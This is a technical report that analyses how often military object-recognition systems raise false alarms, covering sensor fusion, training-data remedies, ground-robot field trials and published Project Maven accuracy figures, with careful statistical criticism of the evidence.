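### Measuring something new

A second camera is more likely to make independent errors if it measures a different physical quantity. Polarised thermal imaging is one way to do this. Heat radiation that leaves a smooth surface at a slant vibrates slightly more strongly in one direction than in others. Leaves and soil are rough, so these differences largely average out. A camera with filters at four angles can calculate the degree of polarisation as

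P = √((I₀ − I₉₀)² + (I₄₅ − I₁₃₅)²) / (I₀ + I₉₀)

where each I is the brightness through the filter at that angle. A truck's bonnet with readings of 103, 97, 100 and 100 would have a P of 3 per cent. A bush with readings of 100.2, 99.8, 100 and 100 would have a P of 0.2 per cent (invented numbers). Their total brightness is the same, so an ordinary thermal camera couldn't separate them, as happens at thermal crossover.

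This would help less with the sleeping dog, whose coat is rough like the bush, or with a rubbish skip, which is as smooth as a truck. Heat reflected from the surroundings has the opposite polarisation and can cancel the effect if the surroundings are about as warm as the surface. Each filter also blocks roughly half the radiation, which makes noise more of a problem. The physics gives a reason to expect fewer confusions between vehicles and vegetation, but it can't be used on its own to work out a false-alarm rate.

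Hyperspectral imaging divides light into many narrow bands, so it can reveal different spectra in materials that look the same colour. In the mine search by Lekhak and colleagues described earlier, 272 bands did not prevent markers on the ground from causing the worst false alarms. Detection is also harder at a distance, where an object may fill only a fifth of a pixel. The other four-fifths of the signal then comes from the grass, and the difference between that pixel and plain grass shrinks to a fifth. A 272-band image also contains about 90 times as many numbers as a colour image of the same size, which is a lot of data for a small robot to handle.

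*Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection* (2026) tested an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. Colour plus thermal reached an average precision of 83.4 per cent, compared with 74.9 for thermal plus events and 66.3 for colour plus events, so a sensor that measures something unusual does not necessarily make a better pair. The paper also shows night scenes in which adding events as a third input recovered missed objects or removed false alarms, but these are selected examples. A stationary event camera would record almost no signal from a motionless dog.

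A robot can also look again from another angle with the sensor it already has. Gottschalk and colleagues tested a toy version of this by giving each of up to five networks a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different side. Changing the view reduced shared errors more than changing the network did, but the errors were still far from independent. The earlier radar results also suggest that a new angle helps only if the classifier has learned what objects look like from that angle.

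A robot 60 metres from the dog would have to drive about 85 metres in a straight line to see it from the same distance at 90 degrees to its first view. That would take about 30 seconds at 2.8 metres per second, the speed the Polish engineers considered safe off-road. A drone would be faster. Moving closer would capture the dog in more pixels as well as from a new angle, but it may bring the robot within range of a real threat.

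### Changing the training data

Erasing the background improved radar recognition in new places, as described earlier. Developers can pursue the same goal by varying the backgrounds in training, for example by cutting objects out of their pictures and pasting them onto other backgrounds. In the invented example of trucks on dirt tracks, 95 per cent of trucks and 5 per cent of harmless objects stood on a track, so the track multiplied the odds of "truck" by 19. If developers pasted half of all the objects onto new backgrounds, half of which contained a track, tracks would appear with 72.5 per cent of trucks and 27.5 per cent of harmless objects. The factor would fall to about 2.6, and the estimated probability that the rubbish skip was a truck would drop from 66 to 21 per cent.

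If the developers moved only the trucks, the factor would still be 14.5 (0.725/0.05), because harmless objects on tracks would remain rare. Pasting can also introduce a new shortcut if every moved object has an unnatural edge.

*YOLOatr* describes a training recipe for thermal images that includes pasting, blending pairs of images and changing their size by up to 30 per cent. The recipe may have contributed to the network's lead of about 11 points over the standard network at 3 kilometres, a distance not used in training. But the developers also changed the network's design, and they did not test the two changes separately at that distance. Results ranged from 62 per cent for the T-72 tank to 16 per cent for the pickup truck. All the images came from the desert, so pasting could not add woods or streets.

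Synthetic images can supply views that no camera has recorded. *YOLOatr* cites a 2019 study by d'Acremont and colleagues, which found that simulated infrared images made recognition more robust to changes in size and viewing angle. It also cites Arif and Mahalanobis (2020), who used a network to generate unseen views of vehicles and reached 68 per cent accuracy for one type of vehicle at 1,000 metres. Because both results concern vehicles, they are weak evidence about harmless objects, which are far more varied and therefore harder to simulate.

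Developers can reduce false alarms more directly by adding harmless look-alikes to the training data. They run a trained detector on scenes without threats, label everything it flags as harmless and train it again. Suppose skips and hay bales cause 60 of the 100 false alarms in the worked example, and retraining removes nine-tenths of those. Precision then rises from 9 to 17 per cent, but 46 false alarms remain, 40 of them from objects that nobody thought to photograph. The detector may also start to miss trucks that look like skips.

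Evidence from infrared images suggests that results depend on the background. *Anomaly-Aware YOLO* (Ciocarlan, Le Hégarat-Mascle and Lefebvre, 2025) includes comparisons with SIRST-5K, a detector trained on many synthesised negative examples. On the SIRST images, which show mainly sky, SIRST-5K raised 0.02 false alarms per image, while seven other detectors of the same general type raised 0.04 to 0.08. On the IRSTD1k images, which include woods and buildings, it raised 0.14, in the middle of the others' range of 0.10 to 0.20. The detectors also differ in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra examples.

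### Letting the software answer "none of these"

Software can reject unknown objects by using the classifier's raw scores, which contain information that softmax discards. In the earlier example, subtracting 10 from each of the dog's raw scores left the softmax result unchanged but lowered the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials from 2.3 to −7.7. Software could therefore reject objects for which this logarithm is low. The method fails when an unknown object produces high raw scores, as a dog might if it were lying like a person.

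Rejecting detections also means missing some real threats. If a rule rejected 80 per cent of the false alarms in the worked example and 5 per cent of the real threats, about 20 false alarms and 9 real threats would remain. Precision would be 31 per cent, the same as with two sensors that share a fifth of their false alarms.

Suttorp and colleagues tested whether software can tell when it is likely to be wrong. On average, their fused confidence was within about 6 percentage points of the actual success rate. It was much less useful for picking out individual mistakes in locating the drone, with an AUC of 0.626, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The software's uncertainty about the position of the box did better, at 0.739. A robot that withheld its least certain answers on this basis would still act on many wrong ones.

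Anomaly detection starts from the background instead of the list of labels. AA-YOLO, the detector that Ciocarlan and colleagues developed, adds a statistical test to the YOLO family of networks. The network describes each position in the image by eight numbers, none of them negative. The test assumes that in plain background each number follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. If y is the sum of the eight numbers divided by their average value across the image, the probability that background would produce a sum at least that large is

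F = e^(−y) · (1 + y + y²/2! + … + y⁷/7!)

At an ordinary position, y is about 8 and F is 0.45. Where y is 24, three times the average, F is about 1 in 21,000. The smaller F is, the higher the score for "object here". During training, the network learns to push background towards zero and targets far above zero.

However, F is not a real false-alarm rate, because the test treats the eight numbers as independent, which Ciocarlan and colleagues call a simplification. In one experiment they used a detection threshold of 0.1, which by their formulas corresponds to an F of around e^(−200), too small to be a believable probability. The method therefore has to be judged by how it performs in experiments.

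They added the test to five detectors and measured the results on the IRSTD1k images, with about 200 images in the test set.

| Detector | False alarms per image, without → with the test | Share of targets found, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7-tiny | 0.24 → 0.07 | 86.1% → 90.1% |
| YOLOv7-tiny with two published changes | 0.10 → 0.13 | 83.4% → 91.1% |
| YOLOv5-seg | 0.14 → 0.16 | 85.1% → 91.1% |
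| YOLOv7 | 0.10 → 0.09 | 92.3% → 89.4% |
| YOLOv9-tiny | 0.08 → 0.09 | 88.1% → 89.4% |

Only the first detector had a large drop in false alarms. Most of the others found more targets with slightly more false alarms, and the large YOLOv7 found fewer targets. On the simpler SIRST images, the first detector raised no false alarms with the test, but that set has only about 85 test images. A detector that averages 1 false alarm per 100 images would have about a 43 per cent chance of raising none on a set that size.

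The method did well in harder conditions. After training on just 25 images, the AA-YOLO detectors kept at least 90 per cent of their full performance on SIRST. When Ciocarlan and colleagues added random noise to the test images, the best AA-YOLO version beat EFLNet, a much larger detector, by more than 4 points on F1, a score that combines precision with the share of targets found. When they trained on SIRST and tested on IRSTD1k, the anomaly test raised the F1 of YOLOv7-tiny by 12.5 points, to within 7.4 points of the score achieved by training on IRSTD1k itself.

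They also tried scenes without a target, which most benchmarks leave out. AA-YOLO found the drone in two phone photographs and raised no false alarms in two others without a drone. EFLNet raised many false alarms, including one in an empty sky. This is the right kind of test for a robot that rarely meets a threat, but two scenes without a target are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

AA-YOLO treats small, unusual things as targets, which limits its use on the ground, where a lone dog in a field fits that description. It can suppress false alarms from leaves and rocks that look like the rest of the scene, but it cannot distinguish dangerous anomalies from harmless ones. It also tended to miss large or numerous objects, such as rows of parked aircraft in aerial images, because they did not stand out from the background. It might miss a column of trucks for the same reason.

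### What the remedies cost a small robot

The anomaly test adds only about 5 per cent to the computing that YOLOv7-tiny needs. A second camera adds much more. Hou and colleagues' detector needs 7.5 billion operations for each pair of images, compared with 4.1 billion for one camera. If a robot's computer could handle at most 30 frames a second with one camera, it would manage about 16 with two, ignoring other delays. At 2.8 metres per second, the robot would travel 17 centimetres between frames instead of 9, which hardly matters. With two cameras, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel more than a metre between frames.

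Operation counts are only a rough guide to speed. *YOLOatr* takes 4.5 milliseconds per image, but that was measured on a graphics processor made for data centres. Hou and colleagues make no claim about speed, because choosing how to weight the two cameras adds delays that the count doesn't include.

Missed threats may be the more serious problem. Requiring two sensors to agree cuts detection from 95 to 90 per cent, which nearly doubles the number of missed threats. If the robot then applied the rejection rule from the example, it would find about 86 per cent of threats. The 20 false alarms common to both sensors would fall to 4, and precision would reach 68 per cent. This assumes that the rule works as well on those 20 objects as on any others, but it would probably reject fewer of them because both sensors had already classed them as threats.

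## Field trials of ground robots off the road

In a laboratory test, mistaking a bush for a rock only lowers a network's score. A moving robot that makes this mistake detours or stops, and one that mistakes a rock for a bush hits the rock. The National Research Council's 2002 study of Army ground vehicles describes many such errors from drives through fields and woods. The vehicles' speeds and sensors are now outdated, but two of the problems the study describes are still useful for understanding newer trials: telling passable grass from a rock, and seeing a ditch in time to stop.

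By 2002, robots could follow well-marked roads fairly well. In 1995, the RALPH system steered a van for 2,796 miles of a 2,850-mile drive across the United States, while a person controlled its speed and changed lanes. RALPH could use lane markings, worn tarmac or even a trail of oil drops, because these run parallel to the road. This progress was useful because the Army planned for 70 to 85 per cent of vehicle movement to be on roads of some kind, but open ground such as a meadow lacks these parallel features.

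Off the road, a robot must work out whether something is there, where it is, how big it is and what it is. Geometry alone can answer the first three questions but not the fourth, which decides whether the robot can drive on. That decision also depends on the vehicle and its speed. According to AFCEA's *Perception Guides the Future of Automatons*, an interview with Clinton Kelly, who worked on the 2002 study, a 15-centimetre rock hardly affects a Humvee (the Army's light truck) at low speed but could damage it at 64 kilometres an hour.

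### Grass, bushes and rocks

In August 1987 the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled robot built for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, made the first cross-country drive guided by its own sensors. The National Academies Press' *Historical Perspective*, an appendix to a 2002 study, reports that in these trials the vehicle travelled at 3.5 to 5 kilometres an hour and completed about three-quarters of its drives. The software looked for shapes that stood up from the ground, so a dense bush, which returns a cloud of laser points, counted as an obstacle even if the vehicle could push through it.

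The Army met the same problem in Demo III, a programme that ran from 1998 to 2002 with robots weighing about 1.5 tonnes. In Maryland in 1999, a robot using stereo cameras mistook clumps of tall grass for hazards and steered around them. The engineers then added lidar and improved the stereo software. In Kentucky the next year, the robot mistook the tops of tall grass for the ground, so open ground beyond the grass looked like a drop, and the robot avoided it.

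By late 2001, the robots could push through brush and small trees at Fort Indiantown Gap in Pennsylvania. Their software divided the space ahead into small cubes and counted the laser points in each. If the count was below a threshold, the robot treated the contents as vegetation thin enough to drive through. To use invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 20 points, thin grass returns 8 and a dense bush returns 40. The robot would drive through the grass and go round the bush. But if a rock behind the grass adds only 6 points, because the grass intercepts most of the laser pulses, the total is 14 and the robot drives into the rock.

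A lower threshold would avoid that collision but cause more detours around harmless plants. Classifying the points might have helped, but the software simply assumed that they came from vegetation. Members of the National Research Council's committee who watched the demonstration noted that the team knew beforehand that the brush concealed no obstacles. The demonstration therefore showed that the robots could get through safe brush, but not that they could tell it from dangerous brush.

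The committee also saw robots mistake climbable slopes for impassable ground, and an operator had to step in. One robot drove into a dead end because it couldn't see far enough.

Recognising materials was an obvious way to improve on counting points. In a 2002 experiment that the study cites, Castaño and colleagues used texture to sort pictures from a Demo III robot into soil, trees, bushes, grass and sky. Their software was right 74 to 99 per cent of the time in daylight, depending on the category, and 77 to 99 per cent with thermal images at night. It was too slow to run on the robot and had no label for rock.

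### Ditches and holes

A rock rises into the robot's view, but the near edge of a ditch hides most of what lies below it. If the sensor is at height h and the ditch is w wide and begins at distance R, the gap between its near and far edges covers an angle of roughly

hw / (R(R + w))

while a rock of height H covers about H/R. Doubling the distance halves the apparent height of the rock but cuts that of the ditch to about a quarter. The table applies this geometry to a ditch 1 metre wide and a rock 50 centimetres high, on flat ground, with a sensor whose pixels each cover 2.5 milliradians.

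| What the robot looks at | Pixels at 10 m | At 15 m | At 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, sensor 2 m up | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| Ditch, sensor 2 m up | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Ditch, sensor 1.5 m up | 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Ditch, sensor 0.6 m up | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |

The National Research Council assumed that stereo cameras can reliably detect an upright obstacle if it spans 10 pixels from top to bottom. The rock spans that many at 20 metres, but the ditch spans fewer even at 10 metres. This roughly matches experiments reported in the study, in which a sensor about 2 metres above the ground, with pixels of that size, could not reliably detect ditches and similar hazards more than 10 to 15 metres ahead.

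By Kelly's figures, a Humvee needs up to about 8 metres to stop from 16 kilometres an hour, 18 metres from 32 and 34 metres from 64. A robot that detects a ditch 10 to 15 metres away could therefore stop in time only at the lowest of these speeds. Kelly recommended mounting a sensor at least 1.5 metres up, since one at 0.6 metres won't detect a hole in time. A taller robot is easier for an enemy to see, however, and the study suggested masts or pictures from a drone as alternatives.

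Smaller rocks also become dangerous at higher speeds. Kelly estimated that the smallest obstacle a Humvee must avoid is about 30 centimetres at the lowest speed, 15 at the middle one and 10 at the highest. To put 10 pixels across a 10-centimetre rock 34 metres away, each pixel must cover about 0.3 milliradians, roughly the resolution at the centre of the human eye. A camera 640 pixels wide would then cover only about 11 degrees of the scene, far too little for a vehicle that may have to turn. The study proposed a camera that turns towards whatever looks suspicious, but other software must then decide what looks suspicious.

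Water makes the task even harder because a shallow puddle and a flooded ditch can have the same surface. Still water reflects lidar pulses away from the robot, so a missing return can be a sign of water. Software can also search camera images for patches without texture, which works if the water reflects the sky but fails if it reflects trees. None of the methods the study reviewed worked everywhere.

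### Driving over unknown ground

Engineers first tried the Demo III driving software on a Humvee, which drove itself at up to 35 kilometres an hour across rolling meadows where large trees and shrubs were the only obstacles. In earlier trials, people had driven Humvees at up to 60 kilometres an hour on similar terrain. The National Research Council warned against judging progress by speed, because speed depends so much on the terrain and on what the team knows about it beforehand.

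According to the National Academies Press, the Autonomous Land Vehicle could reliably detect only obstacles of about 60 to 90 centimetres or larger, and its engineers chose routes without smaller ones. Demo II, in the 1990s, and Demo III also used obstacles that the robots could detect. Trials like these can't show how often a robot would miss the obstacles that organisers excluded, such as hidden stumps.

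Operator interventions per kilometre on an unfamiliar route would have been a more informative measure. The study gives no intervention rates for Demo III. It found no standard way to score off-road driving and no data from terrain the team had not seen. The published results were not enough to establish that Demo III had done better than Demo II, though the study describes this as likely.

DARPA's PerceptOR programme was meant to fill that gap. Operators were not to see the terrain or tune the software to it beforehand, and the tests were to include night and bad weather. The vehicles carried colour and thermal stereo cameras and several laser scanners, and AFCEA reports that engineers also tried a radar for finding rocks hidden in grass. According to the study, results were expected in two to three years.

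Another DARPA programme, Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), had robots learn which ground was passable instead of relying on fixed rules. Some learned from human demonstrations. Others used self-supervision, producing their own training labels, for instance by recording what the ground they had just crossed looked like. This should help with grass, because a robot that has driven through a clump has evidence that clumps are passable. It should help less with rocks and ditches, because the robot would have to drive into them to get the same kind of evidence.

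*Using perception cues for context-aware navigation in dynamic outdoor environments* (Wigness, Rogers and colleagues, 2021), written by Army and university engineers who took up this work, describes LAGR as the state of the art of its time. It also mentions robots that later drove several kilometres through unfamiliar terrain using costs learned from human drivers. According to the paper, however, these systems understood little about a scene beyond which parts were passable. That may be enough for steering, but a robot that has to report what it has found needs to understand more.

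### The 2014 tests in a mock town

The Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, a partnership begun in 2010 between the Army Research Laboratory, universities and companies, wanted robots to do both. *US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance 2014 Capstone Experiment* (Childers, Lennon and colleagues, 2016) describes the alliance's main trial, again at Fort Indiantown Gap. The site was a training town of nine full-size buildings with paved streets, so the trial tested a whole robot among clutter rather than on rough ground.

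An operator told a small wheeled robot to "screen the back of the building". The robot had to label the objects in its camera images, combine the labels with lidar points, work out where the unseen back of the building must be, drive there, find a door and then detect people coming out. A human observer gave 11 of the 17 runs the full score of 100 and the other six between 20 and 80.

In one of the successful runs, the robot's map showed a car and a traffic barrel beside a bar, but neither was there. The robot still reached the right place and detected the pedestrian. Childers and colleagues conclude that this kind of error did little harm unless the robot was using the nonexistent object as a landmark or goal. That is reasonable for navigation, but a robot reporting vehicles to a commander would have sent a false report, and the run would still have scored 100.

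The report attributes none of the failures to errors in understanding the route, detecting doors or detecting pedestrians, and lists software crashes, a flat battery and communication faults among the causes. But an outside evaluator might have counted two of them as perception failures. In one run, the robot headed for the wrong building and the team stopped it. In another, it was about to hit a wall that it "may not have seen", which the researchers attributed to a slow network.

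After the wrong-building run, the team started the robot closer to the church it was supposed to find, to give it a clearer view. The organisers had also chosen tasks that earlier tests had shown the robot could do. Eleven successes in 17 runs would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 38 to 86 per cent, even if the runs had been independent attempts at a single task.

An indoor test in the same series varied conditions more systematically. A robot with an arm had to find and lift a red fuel can. It succeeded in 15 of 25 runs, partly succeeded in 7 and failed in 3. The direction the can faced affected recognition because the software relied on seeing the spout. Objects near the can hindered the arm more than the camera, a difference that a test on stored images would not reveal.

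### Retraining the software in the field

Changes in scenery can quickly make a trained network unreliable. During Demo II, a road-following network trained on a road lined with tall grass became less reliable after the grass was cut and turned brown. To deal with such changes, the Alliance retrained the software at the site where the robot was about to work.

*An integrated perception pipeline for robot mission execution in unstructured environments* (Narayanan, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) describes a field trial at a military training village with gravel roads and a market. The team first tried a detector trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. It missed barrels, fuel pumps and windows, and wrongly reported a cow. Only five of its categories matched objects that the Alliance wanted the robot to find, but it did better on people and chairs than the detector the team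 later retrained.

To collect data for retraining, an operator drove the robot round the village while it recorded video with the camera it would later use. The team kept 3 or 10 of every 30 frames, the number recorded each second, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. They also took extra video of rare objects from several sides. Two visits, in autumn and in summer, produced more than 60,000 frames.

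An outside company then drew a box around each object and gave it one of 38 labels. During field experiments, the company's workers did this overnight and the Alliance's staff checked the boxes the next day. Software filled in boxes between frames, but labeling a picture still took several minutes. At three minutes each, 1,000 pictures would take 50 hours of work, so finishing overnight requires many people and a good connection to them. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that this would be practical on a battlefield.

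The labels needed checking because some were wrong or inconsistent, a problem called label noise. If one worker draws a box around a half-hidden barrel and another ignores it, training rewards the network for finding the barrel in one picture and penalises it for finding a similar one in the next.

The remaining problem was class imbalance. The video contained thousands of doors and windows but very few chairs or fuel pumps, so a network could reduce its training error substantially by learning mainly to recognize doors and windows. The team removed pictures that showed only the most common objects and merged similar labels, such as "car", "truck" and "police truck", into "vehicle". Training on 51,864 pictures then took about four hours on four graphics processors. The team saved the network at intervals, chose the version that performed best on 9,047 other pictures and loaded it onto the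 robot, where it processed about five pictures a second.

They compared networks trained before and after the filtering and merging by testing them on 3,317 frames from videos not used in training. The table shows the average precision for some of the objects.

| Object | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 71.9% | 96.1% |
| People | 56.8% | 61.0% |
| Barrel | 35.4% | 65.0% |
| Fuel can | 11.7% | 70.8% |
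| Chair | 16.1% | 14.6% |
| Weapons | 0% | 1.8% |
| Mean of all classes | 16.8% | 51.2% |

The overall gain is large, but the experiment can't separate the effect of balancing the pictures from that of shortening the list. Weapons, probably the most important class for a soldier, remained almost undetectable. Narayanan and colleagues also note that false positives were still common for many classes, especially windows and market produce. The test videos came from the same village as the training videos, so the figures measure how well the robot recognized objects in a place it had been trained on. The paper includes examples of the robot finding a person and a barrel at another site, but no error rates for that site.

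The published list of 38 labels includes gravestones, toilets and a school bus, but no animals. A robot using it would either mislabel a sleeping dog or not report it at all.

### The rifle that wasn't there

Because weapons were so hard to detect, the Alliance also trained detectors for rifles alone. Rifles are thin and have little texture, and hands and arms cover parts of them. A rifle 1 metre long and 8 centimetres deep, held at 45 degrees, fills only about 14 per cent of the box that a labeller draws around it. The rest is mostly the person carrying it and the background, so the network can easily learn to rely on those instead of the rifle.

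A detector trained on hand-labelled pictures had an average precision of 78.7 per cent on rifles in plain view and 33.2 per cent on largely hidden ones. A detector trained only on synthetic pictures scored 53.5 and 16.8 per cent. Software made the synthetic pictures by pasting rifles onto photographs of relevant places. This takes far less work than labelling, but the pictures showed no hands around the rifles.

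Narayanan and colleagues considered the synthetic version acceptable because it could find 20 per cent of rifles with almost no false alarms, and a robot sees the same rifle many times. If the looks were independent, ten would find the rifle 89 per cent of the time, but the real figure is probably lower because errors tend to recur in successive frames.

Wigness and colleagues put a detector trained on both kinds of picture into a robot that acted on the detections. The robot drove 50 to 100 metres through a mock village of buildings and gravel roads. It normally kept to the edge of the road. It gave pedestrians room, and if it detected a rifle, it moved along walls for cover. To limit false alarms, the engineers ignored low-confidence detections and counted a rifle only if it was detected in three frames in a row.

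The robot completed 11 of 12 trials as intended. In the other, a false rifle detection sent it into cover before any armed person had appeared. The check on detections covered only three frames, which span less than half a second at five frames a second, so an object that looks like a rifle from one angle can easily pass. The robot also could not leave cover mode until it reached its goal, so the false detection affected the rest of the drive.

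The 12 trials covered between 0.6 and 1.2 kilometres in total and produced one false switch, or roughly one per kilometre. With only one event, the true rate could be many times lower or several times higher. Every trial was supposed to include an armed person, so the results don't show how often the robot would take cover in a village where nobody carried a rifle. It never detected a real rifle more than 11.5 metres away, which would be late for a robot trying to hide from one.

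Its pedestrian tracker used size, distance travelled and time spent moving to separate people from barrels and posts. A person lying still would provide little evidence on the last two.

### Progress since the early trials

The 2021 robot's onboard neural network labelled every pixel of about seven pictures a second as one of 12 things, including grass, gravel, trees and vehicles. The earlier study, of the 2002 robots, had found that real-time software could distinguish about four kinds of terrain, and only in daylight. In a village that was not in its training data, the network labelled close to 90 per cent of pixels correctly, although this figure comes from 137 frames of a single video.

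Labelling grass more accurately didn't solve the problem of rocks in the grass, because the 12 labels didn't include "rock" or "ditch". The network would have to label a rock as "object", a catch-all class on which it did poorly, partly because such things were small and rare in the training pictures. The robot relied on its lidar for much of its obstacle detection. It used its terrain labels only up to 5 metres ahead, because a longer map would have needed more computing power.

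Public collections of off-road images should help supply labels. Narayanan and colleagues describe RUGD, a set of robot videos recorded mainly off the road, with labels for the terrain but very few for objects. RELLIS-3D, from Texas, and the German collection GOOSE add labelled lidar scans, so developers can train software to use colour and shape together. But a stump hidden in grass is labelled only if the people labelling the data could see it.

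DARPA's more recent RACER programme again focused on speed, using larger vehicles that drove themselves across rough country. Faster robots need to recognise smaller obstacles from farther away, so progress in speed is some evidence of progress in perception. But a top speed is still weak evidence of how well a robot tells grass from rocks unless the organisers also report how often an operator stepped in, why, and whether the team had seen the ground before.

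Driving a whole robot exposed errors that a test on stored pictures would have missed, such as the dead end in 2001, the slow network in 2014 and the false rifle detection that changed the robot's behaviour for the rest of a run. But the Army paid for these trials, and its researchers helped to design and score them. The 2001 and 2014 trials were at the same Pennsylvania base, and the later ones were in training villages where the same team could return to collect more pictures. None of the trials measured how often a robot would raise a false alarm during weeks of driving through unfamiliar country.

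## Accuracy reported from military exercises and operations

Armed forces use recognition software in war but publish very little about how often it is wrong. Most of the public figures concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended to satellite images. The project's budget is classified, and it has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*).

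The military also used Maven before testing it much. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, writes that the project's first chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, pushed for using "minimally tested systems in hot wars". He believed software would improve only if soldiers used it. Most of the later figures come through Katrina Manson, who covers military technology for Bloomberg. They appear in her articles, interviews and book, and in reviews of the book, so they are not independent of one another.

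Nearly all the accuracy figures reported from military exercises and operations are single percentages, which can mean at least three things. "80 per cent accurate" may mean that the software found 80 per cent of the real objects, that 80 per cent of its detections were right, or that it correctly labelled 80 per cent of the objects that someone had already marked.

### Maven's first months

The earliest figures, from December 2017, appear in a Defense One report reposted by the blog Deep Blue Horizon (2017). The report describes a trial in the Middle East with video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. After a few days, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time. After just over a week and a handful of updates, it reached about 80 per cent. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated only the 80 per cent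 figure. Neither account includes the number of objects or the method used to check the labels. The developers were also adjusting the software to the place where they measured its accuracy, so the gain might not have carried over to another country.

Maven's software performed much worse in Somalia in the same year. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the marks on the screen flickered because the software judged each frame separately. At 30 frames a second, software that finds a truck in 80 per cent of frames misses it in about six frames every second. Maven's software also detected everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using it. According to Kraus, more than half of its detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan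 the next year, trees as people and rocks as buildings.

The 80 per cent from the Middle East and the "more than half wrong" from Somalia may reflect differences between the two places, but both could also be true of the same software. Suppose a scene contains 100 real objects, and the software finds and correctly names 80 of them. If it also mistakenly marks 100 trees, rocks and clouds, it has made 180 detections, and 56 per cent of them are wrong.

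The software also had some successes. During one raid in Somalia, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. On another occasion, when American forces were about to launch a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second.

A 40-second gap could easily decide whether a bystander lives, so this is serious evidence that software can help people notice things. It is weaker evidence that the software is accurate, because a program that marked everything would also mark the shepherd quickly, and nobody has published how many rocks this software marked in the same video.

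### From desert to jungle and snow

*Point, click, destroy* gives success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan and 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy in the Philippines fell to 30 per cent or lower, and that both the objects and the background were different there. Accuracy fell further in Shaya's radar experiment, from 96.8 to 22.8 per cent.

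In Ukraine in 2022, the software had trouble recognising objects in snow. It also failed to tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, and mistaking a wreck for a working tank can waste a rocket. Detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. The Americans then collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the software companies retrain their networks. Scores began to recover, though Manson does not give the level they reached. The column supplied many clear examples of Russian tanks, but a network trained on too many images of them on that road could also learn to treat the road as a sign of a tank.

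The team tried more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021 and 2022 and kept about two dozen for Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*. If the team ranked them all on one set of test images, some of those it kept will have scored well partly by luck, and their scores will overstate how well they work on new images.

### Soldiers and software compared

Direct comparisons between people and software are rare. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. In the best-known comparison, which Bloomberg reported in 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. Maven's accuracy fell to about 30 per cent in snow.

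The report has changed slightly in retelling. *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) applies the figures to tanks. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter article, applies the 84 and 60 per cent to "objects" and says the people were analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment Army formation. Neither source gives the number of images. If the analysts and the system were each tested on 25 tanks, a gap of 24 points could just about arise by chance, but with 100 tanks each it would be very unlikely to.

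The software does better as an aid to analysts. Colonel Joseph O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on targeting with AI, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about a test in which software showed analysts where to look. Together they exceeded "95 percent in our capabilities to identify what to look for". That figure is plausible, because if people miss 16 per cent of tanks, software misses 40 per cent, and their misses are independent, both will miss only about 6 per cent.

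But this calculation assumes that the analysts also searched where the software had found nothing. If they checked only the places it flagged, they could not have found more tanks than it did. The software would then have needed a low threshold, which would have produced many false alarms for the analysts to dismiss. O'Callaghan's remark may also refer to a different set of objects from Bloomberg's.

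The corps developed its use of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers in these exercises found targets, checked that they were lawful, assigned them to firing units and fired live rounds. When soldiers noticed that changing weather made the software perform worse, the developers worked with them to improve it. This is good evidence that using the software revealed its faults, but Probasco does not report how large they were.

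In the first exercise, in late 2020, the software only had to find an inflatable tank standing in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In a live-fire exercise that year, the Army hit a tank, its first target located and identified by an AI program, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Armies also use inflatable tanks as decoys, so labeling one a "tank", which was a success in the first exercise, would be a false alarm in a war.

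Other Maven figures measure speed. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. An official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that large language models had since raised it to 5,000. These target counts don't show how many of the targets were labeled correctly.

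### A new viewpoint and a cardboard box

Defense One's original article of December 2021, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, describes an Air Force target recogniser that reported 90 per cent confidence in its answers but was right only 25 per cent of the time. People often repeat the 90 per cent as the program's supposed accuracy, but nobody had measured it. The article's only source for either number is a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson.

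According to Simpson, the program first received data from a sensor that looked at a slant for a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, and was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Because the sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, the case can't show how much the angle alone mattered. Simpson didn't say how many images there were or how accurate the program was under the original conditions.

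He worried more about the system's overconfidence than about its errors. An operator who trusted the confidence scores would expect 90 of every 100 labels to be right, but only 25 would be. Requiring a minimum score would have caught few of those mistakes if the wrong labels scored about as high as the right ones.

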